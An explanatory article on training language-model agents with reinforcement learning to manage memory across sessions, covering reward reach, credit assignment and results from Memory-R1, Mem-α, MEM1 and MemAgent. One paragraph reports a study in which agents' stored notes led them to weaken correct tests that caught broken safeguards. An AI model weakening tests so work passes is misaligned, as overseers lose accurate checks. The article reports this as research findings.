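# Reinforcement learning that rewards memory management by success in later sessions

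## Why a reward that stops at the end of a session ignores memory

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, running code, editing files and answering people. Many agents now store notes during one conversation and read them in a later one. Since 2025 researchers have used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and numerical reward, to teach agents what to store, revise and delete. Writing a note takes work in the current conversation, but any benefit comes in a later one. If training counts reward only until the current conversation ends, it leaves out that benefit.

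### Sessions, context windows and the memory bank

A language model retains nothing between calls. Each one "begins from scratch" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), and the model has only its context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to while producing an answer. A *session* is one continuous interaction, and its transcript leaves the context window when the session ends. Anything that should outlast the session must be kept in a *memory bank*, the stored text (entries, notes or files) that remains after the system clears the transcript. A *write* is any action that adds to, changes or deletes from the memory bank.

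A user mentions in passing on Monday that penicillin gives them a rash, then asks on Friday what to take for a sinus infection. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, and it works just as well if the second question comes weeks later. They built 100 conversations with similar facts scattered among shopping lists and weather requests, then compressed the assistant's record to a fifth of its size. The assistant recalled the facts 97% of the time with the full record, but 0 to 1% of the time after compression, under every compression rule tested.

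In that experiment, one compression rule recalled 83% of the facts when it could already see the user's question, but only 1% when the question came afterwards. Choosing what to keep is easier once you know what someone will ask, but a real assistant has to choose before it knows, every time it writes to a memory bank. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety-critical facts belong in a separate durable store, which is effectively a memory bank.

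Commercial assistants already have memory banks. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn of a conversation and Claude at the end of each session. In the simplest design, the software then pastes the whole list of stored statements in front of the user's next question. The *writer* is the model that maintains the memory bank, and the *reader* is the model that later answers or acts from it, though they may be the same model. According to *Memory-R2* (2026), what an agent writes in one session becomes the state that later sessions inherit, so a write is an action that affects those sessions.

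### How task reward becomes a change in behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model's current way of choosing actions is its *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A *training episode* is the stretch of interaction whose rewards the trainer adds up for one learning update, and a *rollout* is one sampled run through the episode. For agents, the reward mostly comes from the task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the agent earns a reward for completing the task, perhaps smaller ones for progress along the way, and zero otherwise.

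The update follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $s_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The *advantage* $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the change. It measures how much better the action or rollout scored than some baseline, so training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

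In this formula, an action's consequences can affect training only through $A_t$. This matters for memory because $A_t$ entirely omits any consequence that falls outside the episode.

Most work on trained memory uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually learns the baseline with a second network, the value network. This network predicts how much reward is still to come from each point in the text, so different parts of a rollout can receive different advantages. PPO also limits how far one update can push the policy by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20%.

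For language models, that second network is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to get rid of it. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, and computes the advantage as the output's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so a good note in a failed rollout gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. *Credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve a later reward or penalty, gets harder as episodes get longer.

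### A toy case with two sessions

Suppose the agent solves session 1 whether or not it writes a note, and earns a reward of 1. Writing the note takes an extra tool call, so a small penalty on length or effort lowers the reward by 0.05. In session 2, the agent succeeds with probability 0.7 if it has a note and 0.4 if it doesn't.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 (expected) | Total if the episode ends after session 1 | Total if it spans both |
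|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the note | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Skips the note | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Difference | −0.05 | +0.30 | −0.05 | +0.25 |

If the rollout without a note is the baseline, the note's advantage is −0.05 when the episode stops at the end of session 1 and +0.25 when it covers both sessions. Training therefore discourages the note in the first case and encourages it in the second, even though the agent, note and world are the same. The two cases differ in *reward reach*, meaning how long after a write an event can still change the reward for that write.

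Under GRPO, even a penalty of 0.05 for writing a note may matter. Imagine a large group of single-session rollouts in which half write the note, half skip it, and nothing else varies. The rewards are 0.95 and 1.00, the mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so every rollout with a note gets an advantage of −1 and every rollout without one gets +1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a much larger penalty would produce the same advantages. In real training, session 1 would sometimes fail for other reasons, and that variation would dilute the effect. But on tasks the agent has nearly mastered, small penalties account for most of the remaining differences in reward.

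Extending the episode to cover both sessions also adds noise. For the same half-and-half group, the standard deviation rises to about 0.49, nearly all of it from luck in session 2. Rollouts with the note now average about +0.25 after normalisation, but individual results vary widely. Three in ten of them still fail session 2 and receive about −1.2, while four in ten of the rollouts that skipped the note succeed and receive about +1. The signal favours writing the note on average, but the trainer needs many rollouts to detect it.

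Now add two complications. Let *g* be a discount that multiplies any reward earned in session 2, and let *p* be the chance that the reader actually consults the note. An unread note leaves the success rate at 0.4, so the expected success rate with a note is 0.4 + 0.3*p*. The gain from writing is then

−0.05 + *g* × (0.4 + 0.3*p*) − *g* × 0.4 = *g* × *p* × 0.3 − 0.05,

and training favours the note only if

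***g* × *p* × 0.3 > 0.05**, that is, if *g* × *p* is greater than one sixth.

Ending the episode after session 1 is the special case *g* = 0, where no note can ever pay, however useful.

Discounting is usually not why later sessions are ignored. Reinforcement learning on language models tends to set the discount to 1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a session inside the episode normally counts in full. If trainers do discount, a note is worth less the later it is used. With a factor of 0.9 per session, a note that is certain to be read is still worth writing if it is used 17 sessions later, but not 18. With a factor of 0.99 per *step*, a common setting in robot control, it is worth writing only if it is used within 178 steps, and a busy agent could take that many in an afternoon.

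The reading probability *p* is harder to deal with because it changes as the reader learns. If the memory bank holds little of use, training gives the reader no reason to open it, and *p* falls. Once *p* drops below one sixth (with *g* = 1), even a two-session reward discourages writing. A longer episode is therefore not guaranteed to solve the problem, since an agent could settle into neither writing to memory nor reading from it, with each behavior reinforcing the other.

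The general theory is older than language-model agents. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that when an episode has a fixed length, the agent's objective "does not go beyond the time limit". In their example, a simulated hopping robot that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, a "photo finish" that would have left it on the floor if the episode had continued. This is fine in a race, but it is a mistake when the limit is only a convenience of training and the real task continues, as it does for an assistant whose user comes back next week.

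They kept the short episodes and added, at the cut-off, the value network's estimate of the reward still to come. Robots trained this way on 200-step episodes went on hopping for at least a million steps. In the toy case, a value network would take the memory bank at the end of session 1 as input and predict 0.7 with the note and 0.4 without it. PPO has such a network, unlike GRPO, but the network can only learn those two numbers from data about second sessions, so somebody has to run those sessions at some stage.

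### Three meanings of neglect

*Short-horizon neglect* is the hypothesised tendency of a trained agent to undervalue actions that pay off only in later sessions. The toy case gives a reason to expect this tendency but doesn't show that real agents have it. The word "neglect" can also cover three different situations.

A reward that stops at the end of a session gives the agent no training signal for later benefit. You can see this from the reward function without running the agent. But if writing a note didn't affect the current session's reward, its single-session advantage would be zero, and training would neither encourage nor discourage it. The agent would keep whatever note-taking habits it had learned from human text and earlier instruction training, which might be quite good.

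The agent may also learn a habit of skipping notes when writing them lowers its reward. This claim about behaviour requires more than a missing signal. Writing must carry a penalty, training must last long enough for the penalty to change behaviour, and the habit must carry over to settings where notes would help. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model before and after single-session training and by varying the penalty for writing. If the agent skips notes just as often when there is no penalty, the penalty was not the reason.

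The remaining possibility is that the agent lacks skill, and writes and reads its notes badly. There is good evidence that this happens. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models ready-made memories and tested only how they used them. In cases designed to provoke each failure, the median model let irrelevant memories distort its answer 53% of the time and deferred to the user's stored beliefs 97% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, since the researchers searched for memories and questions that would trip models up. Still, a model that brings an irrelevant stored fact into a conversation is using its memory badly rather than neglecting it.

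An agent can also write notes that make its later work worse. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested six frontier models on coding work in which the agent first made legitimate repairs to outdated tests and kept notes on what it had done. In later sessions, those notes led agents to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. This happened partly because the notes overgeneralised and partly because agents applied them too broadly.

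The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Rewarding success in later sessions supplies the missing signal, and with enough training it should reverse a habit of skipping notes. It might also improve the agent's skill at taking notes, since practice with feedback generally improves skill. If an agent remembers better after multi-session training, it is therefore hard to tell whether it stopped neglecting later sessions or never neglected them and only became better at taking notes.

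### Memory by rule and by prompt

Before anyone trained memory with reinforcement learning, engineers designed it by hand. Zhang and colleagues recount that systems such as MemoryBank and MemGPT followed predefined strategies for storing, merging and retrieving text, for instance by fetching the entries closest in meaning to the current question. Other systems dropped entries according to thresholds modelled on human forgetting curves. A language model often wrote the entries, which made these systems look more autonomous than they were. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that such a model was only following a prompt and had no dedicated training in managing memory. The approach needed few resources, and a developer could read the rules and see why an entry had survived, but it worked poorly in situations the rules did not cover.

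A later group of systems let the agent revise its own instructions. In Reflexion, the best known, the agent reviews a failed attempt, writes down what went wrong and consults that text on the next try. Earlier attempts can therefore inform later ones, but the model's weights stay the same, and the agent has only its own commentary to judge which memory helped. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, criticise these methods because they "lack explicit credit assignment". Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights, by training a model to imitate examples of good memory use, but somebody must already know what a good note looks like.

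Reinforcement learning needs no such examples, only a way to score what happens afterwards. An early system, RMM, used a small policy-gradient learner to rank entries that an ordinary search had already retrieved. In 2025, Memory-R1 applied reinforcement learning to the memory writes themselves, and MEM1 applied it to a summary that the agent carries through a long task. Huang and colleagues classify the work since then by how far the reward signal extends in time, from single memory operations through whole tasks to experience accumulated across many tasks. At the longer end, *Learning to Remember* (2026) rewards each session of memory writing with the average score of the question sessions that draw on it, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls. At the shorter end, the reward depends only on whether one change to the memory bank helped with one later answer.

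## Scoring one memory operation by a later answer

The most direct way to reward a memory write for its later use is to make one change to the memory bank, ask a question that depends on that change, and check the answer. Yan, Yang and colleagues trained a memory writer this way in *Memory-R1*, which came out in August 2025 and later appeared at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

### Four operations and a frozen reader

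Memory-R1 has a Memory Manager, which writes memory entries, and an Answer Agent, which reads them. When a new turn of dialogue arrives, a language model extracts any facts worth remembering, and a search finds similar entries in the memory bank. The Manager reads each new fact alongside those entries and chooses one of four operations. ADD creates an entry, UPDATE rewrites one, DELETE removes one, and NOOP leaves the bank as it is. The Manager also writes the text of any new or updated entry.

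Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a man named Andrew, who mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and, in a later session, another dog called Scout. The Manager's prompt instructs it to delete entries that new facts contradict. An untrained Manager wrongly treats the second adoption as a contradiction of the first, so it deletes the entry about Buddy and adds one about Scout. The memory then no longer shows how many dogs Andrew has. The trained Manager instead issues a single UPDATE, so the entry says that Andrew adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout.

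To train the Manager, Yan and colleagues freeze the Answer Agent. The Manager samples an operation, the software applies it, and the Answer Agent uses the resulting memory bank to answer a question. The reward is *exact match*, which is 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. (They also tried a language-model judge's verdict as the reward.) Because the reward is based on the answer, nobody has to label the correct operation.

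Under GRPO, the trainer samples several operations for the same fact and the same bank. Suppose that in a group of four, two samples delete Buddy and two keep both dogs, and the Answer Agent answers "2 dogs" only when both are in the bank. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Only the operation differs between the samples, so there is very little credit assignment to do. The reward doesn't specifically favour UPDATE, because adding Scout as a separate entry would also keep both dogs and would earn the same score if the search returned both entries.

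Freezing the reader also avoids a problem from the toy case, where an agent stops reading because the bank is empty and stops writing because its entries are never read. Here the software searches the bank before every answer, regardless of what the Manager has learned.

Yan and colleagues then train the Answer Agent while holding the Manager fixed. They use the Manager to build memory banks and retrieve 60 entries for each question, 30 for each speaker. The Answer Agent lists the entries it selects as relevant and then answers in about five words, again for an exact-match reward. Training the two parts separately makes it clear which one caused a change in reward. It also means that the Manager learns to write for an Answer Agent that will change afterwards.

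### LoCoMo, MSC and LongMemEval

All the training data came from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two named speakers, each with up to 35 sessions. Yan and colleagues put the average conversation at about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens, although their appendix gives 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. The benchmark's questions include single-hop questions, which need one fact, multi-hop questions, which combine several, and temporal and open-domain questions. Yan and colleagues left out a set of adversarial questions that had no reference answers.

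That left 152 questions for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. Yan and colleagues describe this as a 1:1:8 split, which doesn't fit the question counts. The ratio may refer to conversations instead, since *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoCoMo has ten. If so, all 152 training questions come from one conversation.

Yan and colleagues used the other two benchmarks only for testing. Multi-Session Chat (MSC) contains open-domain conversations that span several sessions, and they used a version whose questions depend on earlier sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, covering facts from a single session, facts spread over several, the order of events, and information that has changed since the user first gave it. Each question normally comes with about 40 sessions of history,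 most of them irrelevant.

### Most of the gain also came from imitation

Yan and colleagues compared Memory-R1 with Mem0, which uses the same four operations but prompts a model to choose among them. They also trained a version to imitate GPT-5's memory management and answers on the same questions. The table gives results on LoCoMo for two open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference, and the judge score comes from a separate language model that marks answers right or wrong.

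| | LLaMA F1 | LLaMA judge | Qwen F1 | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.41 | 45.68 | 30.61 | 53.30 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 42.81 | 58.76 | 39.51 | 61.13 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.05 | 57.54 | 41.72 | 59.53 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.02 | 62.74 | 43.14 | 61.51 |

The headline result is that GRPO raised F1 on LLaMA from 30.41 to 45.02, an improvement of 48%. But imitation reached 42.81, achieving 85% of that gain and scoring higher than the PPO version. On Qwen, imitation achieved 71% of GRPO's F1 gain and came within half a point of its judge score. GRPO's clearest advantage was on multi-hop questions with LLaMA, where its F1 was 35.65, compared with 20.80 for imitation. On Qwen, it scored slightly below imitation on the same questions.

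Imitating GPT-5, a much stronger model, is therefore enough to get most of the improvement over Mem0 without a reward. But reinforcement learning matched or beat that imitation using only questions and reference answers as its signal. This advantage matters most when no stronger model is available to demonstrate good memory management.

The LoCoMo-trained system also beat its baselines on MSC and LongMemEval without further training. Its gains on LongMemEval were largest for factual recall and temporal reasoning. But Yan and colleagues used LongMemEval's "oracle" version, which supplies only the sessions containing the evidence, so the Manager didn't have to find a few useful facts among dozens of irrelevant sessions.

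### How much came from the writer

Yan and colleagues also trained each part of the LLaMA system while leaving the other untrained. These are the GRPO results:

| | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part trained | 26.73 | 47.82 |
| Manager trained | 33.05 | 59.91 |
| Answer Agent trained | 37.54 | 52.87 |
| Both trained | 45.02 | 62.74 |

Training the reader alone raised F1 by 10.8 points, compared with 6.3 for training the writer alone. But training the writer raised the judge score more, by 12.1 points compared with 5.1 for the reader.

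This is probably because F1 penalises wordy answers. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is "Spotify" and the model answers with a correct sentence of 14 words. Only one word overlaps, so the F1 score is 0.13, but a judge gave the answer full marks. A reader trained on exact match learns to give short answers, which raises its F1 even without any new information. The writer can make sure that the facts are in the bank but can't shorten the answer, so the judge scores are better evidence about memory management. On LLaMA, they suggest that the Manager learned something useful.

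The results for other models are less consistent. In another set of Qwen results, GRPO raised the judge score from 41.24 to 57.92 on the 3-billion-parameter model and from 50.80 to 63.50 on the 14-billion one. On the 7-billion model, F1 rose by 12 points but the judge score fell from 58.38 to 57.46, so nearly all of the F1 gain could be a change in wording. The same model's GRPO judge score is 61.51 in the main results, about four points higher. That difference is larger than the gap between GRPO and imitation in either column of judge scores.

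Yan and colleagues argue that a better writer makes training the reader more worthwhile. Training the reader added 15.8 points to the judge score when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, managed the memory bank, and 5.1 when untrained LLaMA did. But with their own trained Manager, training the reader added only 2.8 points, perhaps because an untrained reader already did well with its memory banks.

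### How far the reward reaches

What the Manager can learn about later sessions depends on how much happens between the write and the question. For each training example, GPT-4o-mini builds a temporary memory bank from the turns before the current one in a LoCoMo conversation. Yan and colleagues combine this bank with the current turn and any questions linked to it. They don't define the link, but they say the turn contains information relevant to the question, so it presumably holds at least part of the answer.

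In this procedure, the question comes immediately after the write. It stands in for a later session, which allows the write to be rewarded, but the sessions in between are missing. No later operation can overwrite the entry, and no later entries can crowd it out of the search results. The reward also doesn't reflect any damage that only appears 200 turns later. During training, the Manager works on a memory bank built by GPT-4o-mini, whereas in use it works on one that contains its own earlier mistakes.

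The bank also covers a short stretch of conversation. Yan and colleagues give its length as 24 turns in the description of the data and 50 in the accompanying pseudocode. A 600-turn conversation divided into 35 sessions has about 17 turns per session, so 24 turns would cover one or two sessions and 50 turns about three. If Andrew mentioned Buddy earlier than that, Buddy wouldn't be in the temporary bank when Scout arrived. The Manager then couldn't mistakenly delete him, so training couldn't correct that mistake. The Manager would have to learn to avoid it from conflicting facts that appeared closer together, and apply what it learned to the dogs.

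The choice of turns probably matters even more. A turn with no linked question produces no reward, so the Manager practises only on turns that somebody already knows to be useful. A Manager that stored every fact would do well on this data. The Manager doesn't see the question while it writes, as the comparison of trainable memory systems in *Learning to Remember* confirms, but whoever built the dataset did see it. This training data gives little practice at the hard part of the allergy experiment, which was keeping the one important fact among shopping lists and weather requests.

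Yan and colleagues' appendix also contains a training algorithm that doesn't match this account. It starts from an empty bank, has the Manager process a series of turns, asks one question at the end, and updates the Manager based on the answer. A single reward would therefore cover every operation in the series. It could penalise an operation that destroyed an earlier entry, but it wouldn't show which operation was responsible.

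The equations in the main text fit the one-operation version, since they compare alternative operations on the same fact and the same bank. But the current version of the paper still contains both accounts, so the reported results could come from a reward that spans one turn or many. Only a reward that spans many turns would test whether an entry survives later writes.

Some newer systems credit memory choices over a shorter span than either. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the language model and train a small controller that chooses when to search memory, reuse an old plan, merge entries or forget them. After each task, every choice made during it gets credit from that task's reward, and later choices get more. With GPT-4.1-mini, the controller raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points over the memory system it was built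 around.

This reward suits searching memory and reusing a plan, because both can help with the current task. Merging and forgetting mostly help with later tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such upkeep may benefit future tasks without receiving credit for it. In the terms of the toy case, *g* is 0 for these operations. They may still score well if they happen to occur in successful tasks, but that score doesn't measure their usefulness.

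### When no answer matches exactly

He and colleagues tried a smaller version of the same approach. They built the memory bank by fixed rules and trained only the reader, using Qwen-2.5-7B on a single graphics card. The card's memory limited them to GRPO groups of four. They used exact match as the task reward, and it stayed at zero for several hundred steps. When every answer in a group scores zero, every advantage is also zero, so the model learned nothing about the task.

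They blame the group size. If each sampled answer has a chance *q* of matching exactly, a group of *G* answers contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G.$$

At *q* = 1%, that probability is 4% for a group of four and 72% for a group of 128. He and colleagues say that Memory-R1 used groups of about 128, but Yan and colleagues give 128 as their total batch size, not their group size.

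Group size can't be the whole explanation, though. At a 1% success rate, three hundred steps with four answers each would produce about a dozen matches, but He and colleagues saw none. Their model almost never matched the reference, and at *q* = 0.1% even a group of 128 would contain a match only 12% of the time. The wording of the answers seems a more likely cause. Yan and colleagues asked for answers of fewer than five or six words, while He and colleagues asked only for a concise answer and got replies such as "Your new Samsung TV is 55 inches" where the reference was "55-inch".

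Switching the reward to F1 solved the immediate problem because partly matching answers now received different scores. He and colleagues could then compare training on 152 questions from LoCoMo, 60 from LongMemEval, and all 212 together. They conclude that the mixed set produced the best all-round reader and training on the LongMemEval questions mainly improved reasoning about time.

I would be wary of both conclusions.

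The gains in overall F1 were at most 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores from a language-model judge showed no consistent difference between the readers. The LoCoMo figures also conflict. The mixed set ranks first on overall score, at 0.131, but when the scores for each question type are averaged, LoCoMo-only training ranks first at 0.131 and the mixed set ranks last at 0.120, below the untrained model. On LongMemEval, the mixed set leads with 0.155, against 0.141 for the untrained model. The advantage in reasoning about time is 0.202 against 0.194, on 119 questions.

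Cleaning the memory bank had a larger effect. About half the entries from LongMemEval were long, generic replies by the assistant. When He and colleagues removed them, the average F1 during mixed training rose from 0.159 to 0.194.

### Scoring a whole sequence of writes

Another way to avoid an all-or-nothing reward is to ask many questions of one memory bank. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trained a writer that reads a series of text chunks, usually around ten, and can insert, update or delete entries after each one. The questions come only after the last chunk, when a fixed search and a frozen reader answer up to 100 of them from the final bank. Getting 60 right earns more than getting 50 right, so even a group of eight rollouts usually contains different scores.

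The reward for the writes made at chunk *t* is

$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the score on the questions, and every write in the sequence shares it. $r_{2,t}$ is the fraction of tool calls that ran correctly, $r_3$ rewards a short memory bank, and $r_{4,t}$ is the fraction of operations that another language model labels valid. Because $r_1$ depends on the final bank, an early fact contributes to it only if it remains after all the later writes. Memory-R1's one-operation version does not test this. The drawback of sharing $r_1$ is that a useless write in a good sequence gets the same $r_1$ as the write that stored the answer.

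Training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.389 to 0.642 on held-out data of the kinds it had trained on. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.517 with the same memory tools. The training texts had at most 30,000 tokens, but the agent also worked on texts of more than 400,000. It averaged 0.592 on a separate benchmark, compared with 0.502 for a simple search over the original text. On that benchmark's LongMemEval questions, which most resemble the work of an assistant with a returning user, the simple search scored higher, at 0.581 to the agent's 0.520.

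Much of what the agent learned was to write more. Its average memory bank doubled from 3,900 to 7,900 tokens. On one question-answering dataset, it kept 10,100 tokens from texts of about 10,600, nearly copying them. This is sensible under the reward, because with $\beta$ at 0.05, halving such a bank adds only about 0.024. Halving therefore raises the total reward only if the agent loses fewer than two or three correct answers in a hundred. On book summaries, where a short account is enough, the agent kept about a seventh of the text.

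A stronger reward for brevity had the effect that the toy case predicts for a higher penalty on writing. When Wang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.2, the average score fell to 0.525. On a task that required learning 68 categories from examples, the memory bank shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800 and the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176. The agent was still rewarded for answering later questions, but it discarded information it needed to answer them.

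Removing the reward for valid operations also lowered the average, to 0.543, so the other rewards account for about 60% of the improvement over the untrained model. Wang and colleagues give the weight of the valid-operation reward, $\gamma$, as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another, but their main scores match the run with 0.1.

The training did not cover revising or removing a stored fact when new evidence contradicts it, because the researchers judged the existing datasets for this skill too unrealistic. Most of those datasets were synthetic. The agent had to keep early facts through a long series of writes, but it had little practice deciding whether a new fact, such as news of a second dog, should replace an old one.

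## Training an agent to carry its own summary through a long task

Memory-R1 and Mem-α train a writer to fill a memory bank that a separate reader uses. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), released two months before Memory-R1, trains a single model to do both. Its agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia over many turns, and after each turn the software deletes nearly everything the agent has read and written. The agent can answer correctly at the end only if it has kept copying forward the information it needs.

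### One summary, rewritten every turn

At each turn, the agent writes an *internal state*, a passage in which it summarizes what it has found and reasons about what to do next. It then either issues a search query or gives its final answers. If it searches, the software adds the results to the context. On the next turn, the agent reads the old state, the query and the results, and writes a new state to replace them. Only the instructions and the questions stay in the context throughout. The software also tells the agent how many turns remain because, without a history, it may not know when to stop.

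The agent gets one point for each answer that exactly matches the reference. It gets nothing if its formatting is broken or if the number of answers differs from the number of questions. The reward doesn't score memory directly, so a good summary increases it only by helping the agent answer correctly.

Carrying a summary through the task removes two of the problems in the toy case. The agent gets its reward in the same episode in which it writes the summary. The latest summary is also always in the context, so *p*, the chance that the reader consults the note, is 1. The agent can still write a bad summary and then have to rely on it.

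### Making the update match what the agent saw

Deleting text makes the training update harder to compute. PPO compares the probability of each token under the new weights with its probability under the old ones:

$$\rho_k(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $a_k$ is a token the agent wrote and $s_k$ is the text in its context at the time. In an ordinary conversation, $s_k$ is everything that came before, but in MEM1 it changes from turn to turn.

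Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one long sequence, which they call a masked trajectory. They then apply a *two-dimensional attention mask*, a grid that sets which earlier tokens each token may draw on. For a task with two searches, it works like this:

| Text the agent wrote | What the mask leaves visible | What the mask hides |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, query 1 | Questions | Nothing |
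| State 2, query 2 | Questions, state 1, query 1, results 1 | Nothing |
| State 3, final answers | Questions, state 2, query 2, results 2 | State 1, query 1, results 1 |

Without the mask, the trainer would compute the probability of the final answers as if the first search results were still in the agent's context, and so would adjust the agent's behaviour for a situation it never faces. A second, simpler mask excludes the search results from the update because the agent didn't write them.

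The match is not exact because each state sits at one position in the context as the output of one turn and at another as the input to the next. Reproducing both positions would require two copies of every state, which would make training much slower. Zhou and colleagues keep one copy and say that the shift in position has no significant effect.

Using one copy also makes the update slightly wrong, which they don't discuss. In a language model, the representation of a word carries information from the words it attended to. The single copy of state 2 attended to results 1, so information from results 1 can reach state 3 through it, even though the mask hides the results themselves. The agent can't exploit this during the rollout, because the results are actually deleted there.

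### Two questions in training, sixteen in testing

Questions in existing sets rarely need more than two searches, which is too few to test memory much. Zhou and colleagues therefore combined multiple questions into each task and asked for all the answers at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks with two questions and tested it on tasks with up to 16. The table gives the average number of correct answers per task.

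| | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, full transcript | 0.732 | 1.55 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full transcript | 0.268 | 0.87 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with MEM1's deletions, untrained | 0.262 | 0.97 | 0.396 |
| MEM1 format, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 0.433 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| MEM1 | 0.709 | 1.87 | 1.97 |

On tasks with 16 questions, MEM1 got 3.5 times as many answers right as a model twice its size. Its peak context was 27.1% as many tokens as the larger model's, and it took 29.3% as long.

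But 1.97 correct answers out of 16 is only 12%, compared with 35% on two-question tasks and 23% on eight-question ones. (Another table in the paper has 1.90 instead of 1.97.) Doubling the questions from eight to 16 added only a tenth of a correct answer and almost no time (8.68 seconds per task rose to 8.70), so the agent probably did little extra searching. It had at most 20 turns, with one search per turn, which is tight for 16 questions that may each need two searches. Much of the 3.5-fold advantage exists because the larger model's score drops sharply after eight questions.

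Without any training, having the software delete context cut the 7B model's peak context at 16 questions from about 4,300 tokens to 1,300. Training lowered it further only to 1,000, so nearly all the saving in tokens came from deletion. Training did raise accuracy, from 0.396 to 1.97.

Imitation did far worse here than in Memory-R1, where copying GPT-5 achieved most of the gain. The imitating model trained on tasks with one, two and three questions, more variety than MEM1 had, but still did very badly on tasks with six. One possible reason is that mistakes in a running summary compound. A model trained only on GPT-4o's summaries gets no practice at recovering from its own bad ones. Reinforcement learning provides that practice because the agent has to work from whatever it wrote.

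Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent for WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. It scored 70.87, about the same as AgentLM-13B (70.80) and well above AgentLM-7B (63.60), with a peak context about a third as long as either model's. GPT-4o scored 25.48 with its full transcript but 13.82 with MEM1's deletions, so even a strong model can perform worse when its history is deleted.

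Deleting the history helps less when a task is short enough to fit in the context. On single questions about Wikipedia, MEM1 answered 40.5% correctly. Search-R1, a search agent that was trained on single questions and keeps its full transcript, answered 44.5% correctly. Untrained Qwen2.5-14B also did better than MEM1, at 42.2%, although Zhou and colleagues write that MEM1 scored highest. MEM1's peak token use was about half of Search-R1's.

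### What the agent learned along the way

About 150 steps into training, the number of searches began to drop sharply, though the reward was still rising. Zhou and colleagues think the agent had learned that it could score higher by searching less and answering from little information, because each search was another chance to break the required format. After step 200, the searches increased again and the reward climbed faster.

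A one-point penalty for missing tags, meant to help the agent with the format, made it learn faster but perform worse in the end. It averaged 0.466 correct answers on two-question tasks instead of 0.709, and its peak context was 515 tokens instead of 640. The reward for brevity in Mem-α, another term unrelated to the answers, also led to less text and fewer correct answers.

### A fixed-size memory for very long documents

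A month after MEM1, *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to reading long documents. The agent receives a question and reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and once the document ends, it answers from the memory alone.

Yu and colleagues treat each chunk as a separate conversation during training, so every update uses the exact context the agent had and needs no special mask. Credit assignment is simpler and cruder than in MEM1. For rollout $i$ in a group of 16, with final reward $R_i$, every token in every conversation gets the same advantage:

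$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})$$

As in basic GRPO, sensible rewrites in a failed rollout share the blame.

The trained agent still works well on documents much longer than those it was trained on. Most of the training documents had about 28,000 tokens, or six chunks, and the longest had 60,000. On test documents of 3.5 million tokens, which require about 700 rewrites, the 14-billion-parameter agent answered 71.1% of questions correctly, compared with 80.5% at 7,000 tokens. The accuracy of a Qwen model of the same size with a million-token context window fell to zero at 896,000 tokens. The same workflow without reinforcement learning also became much less accurate as documents grew.

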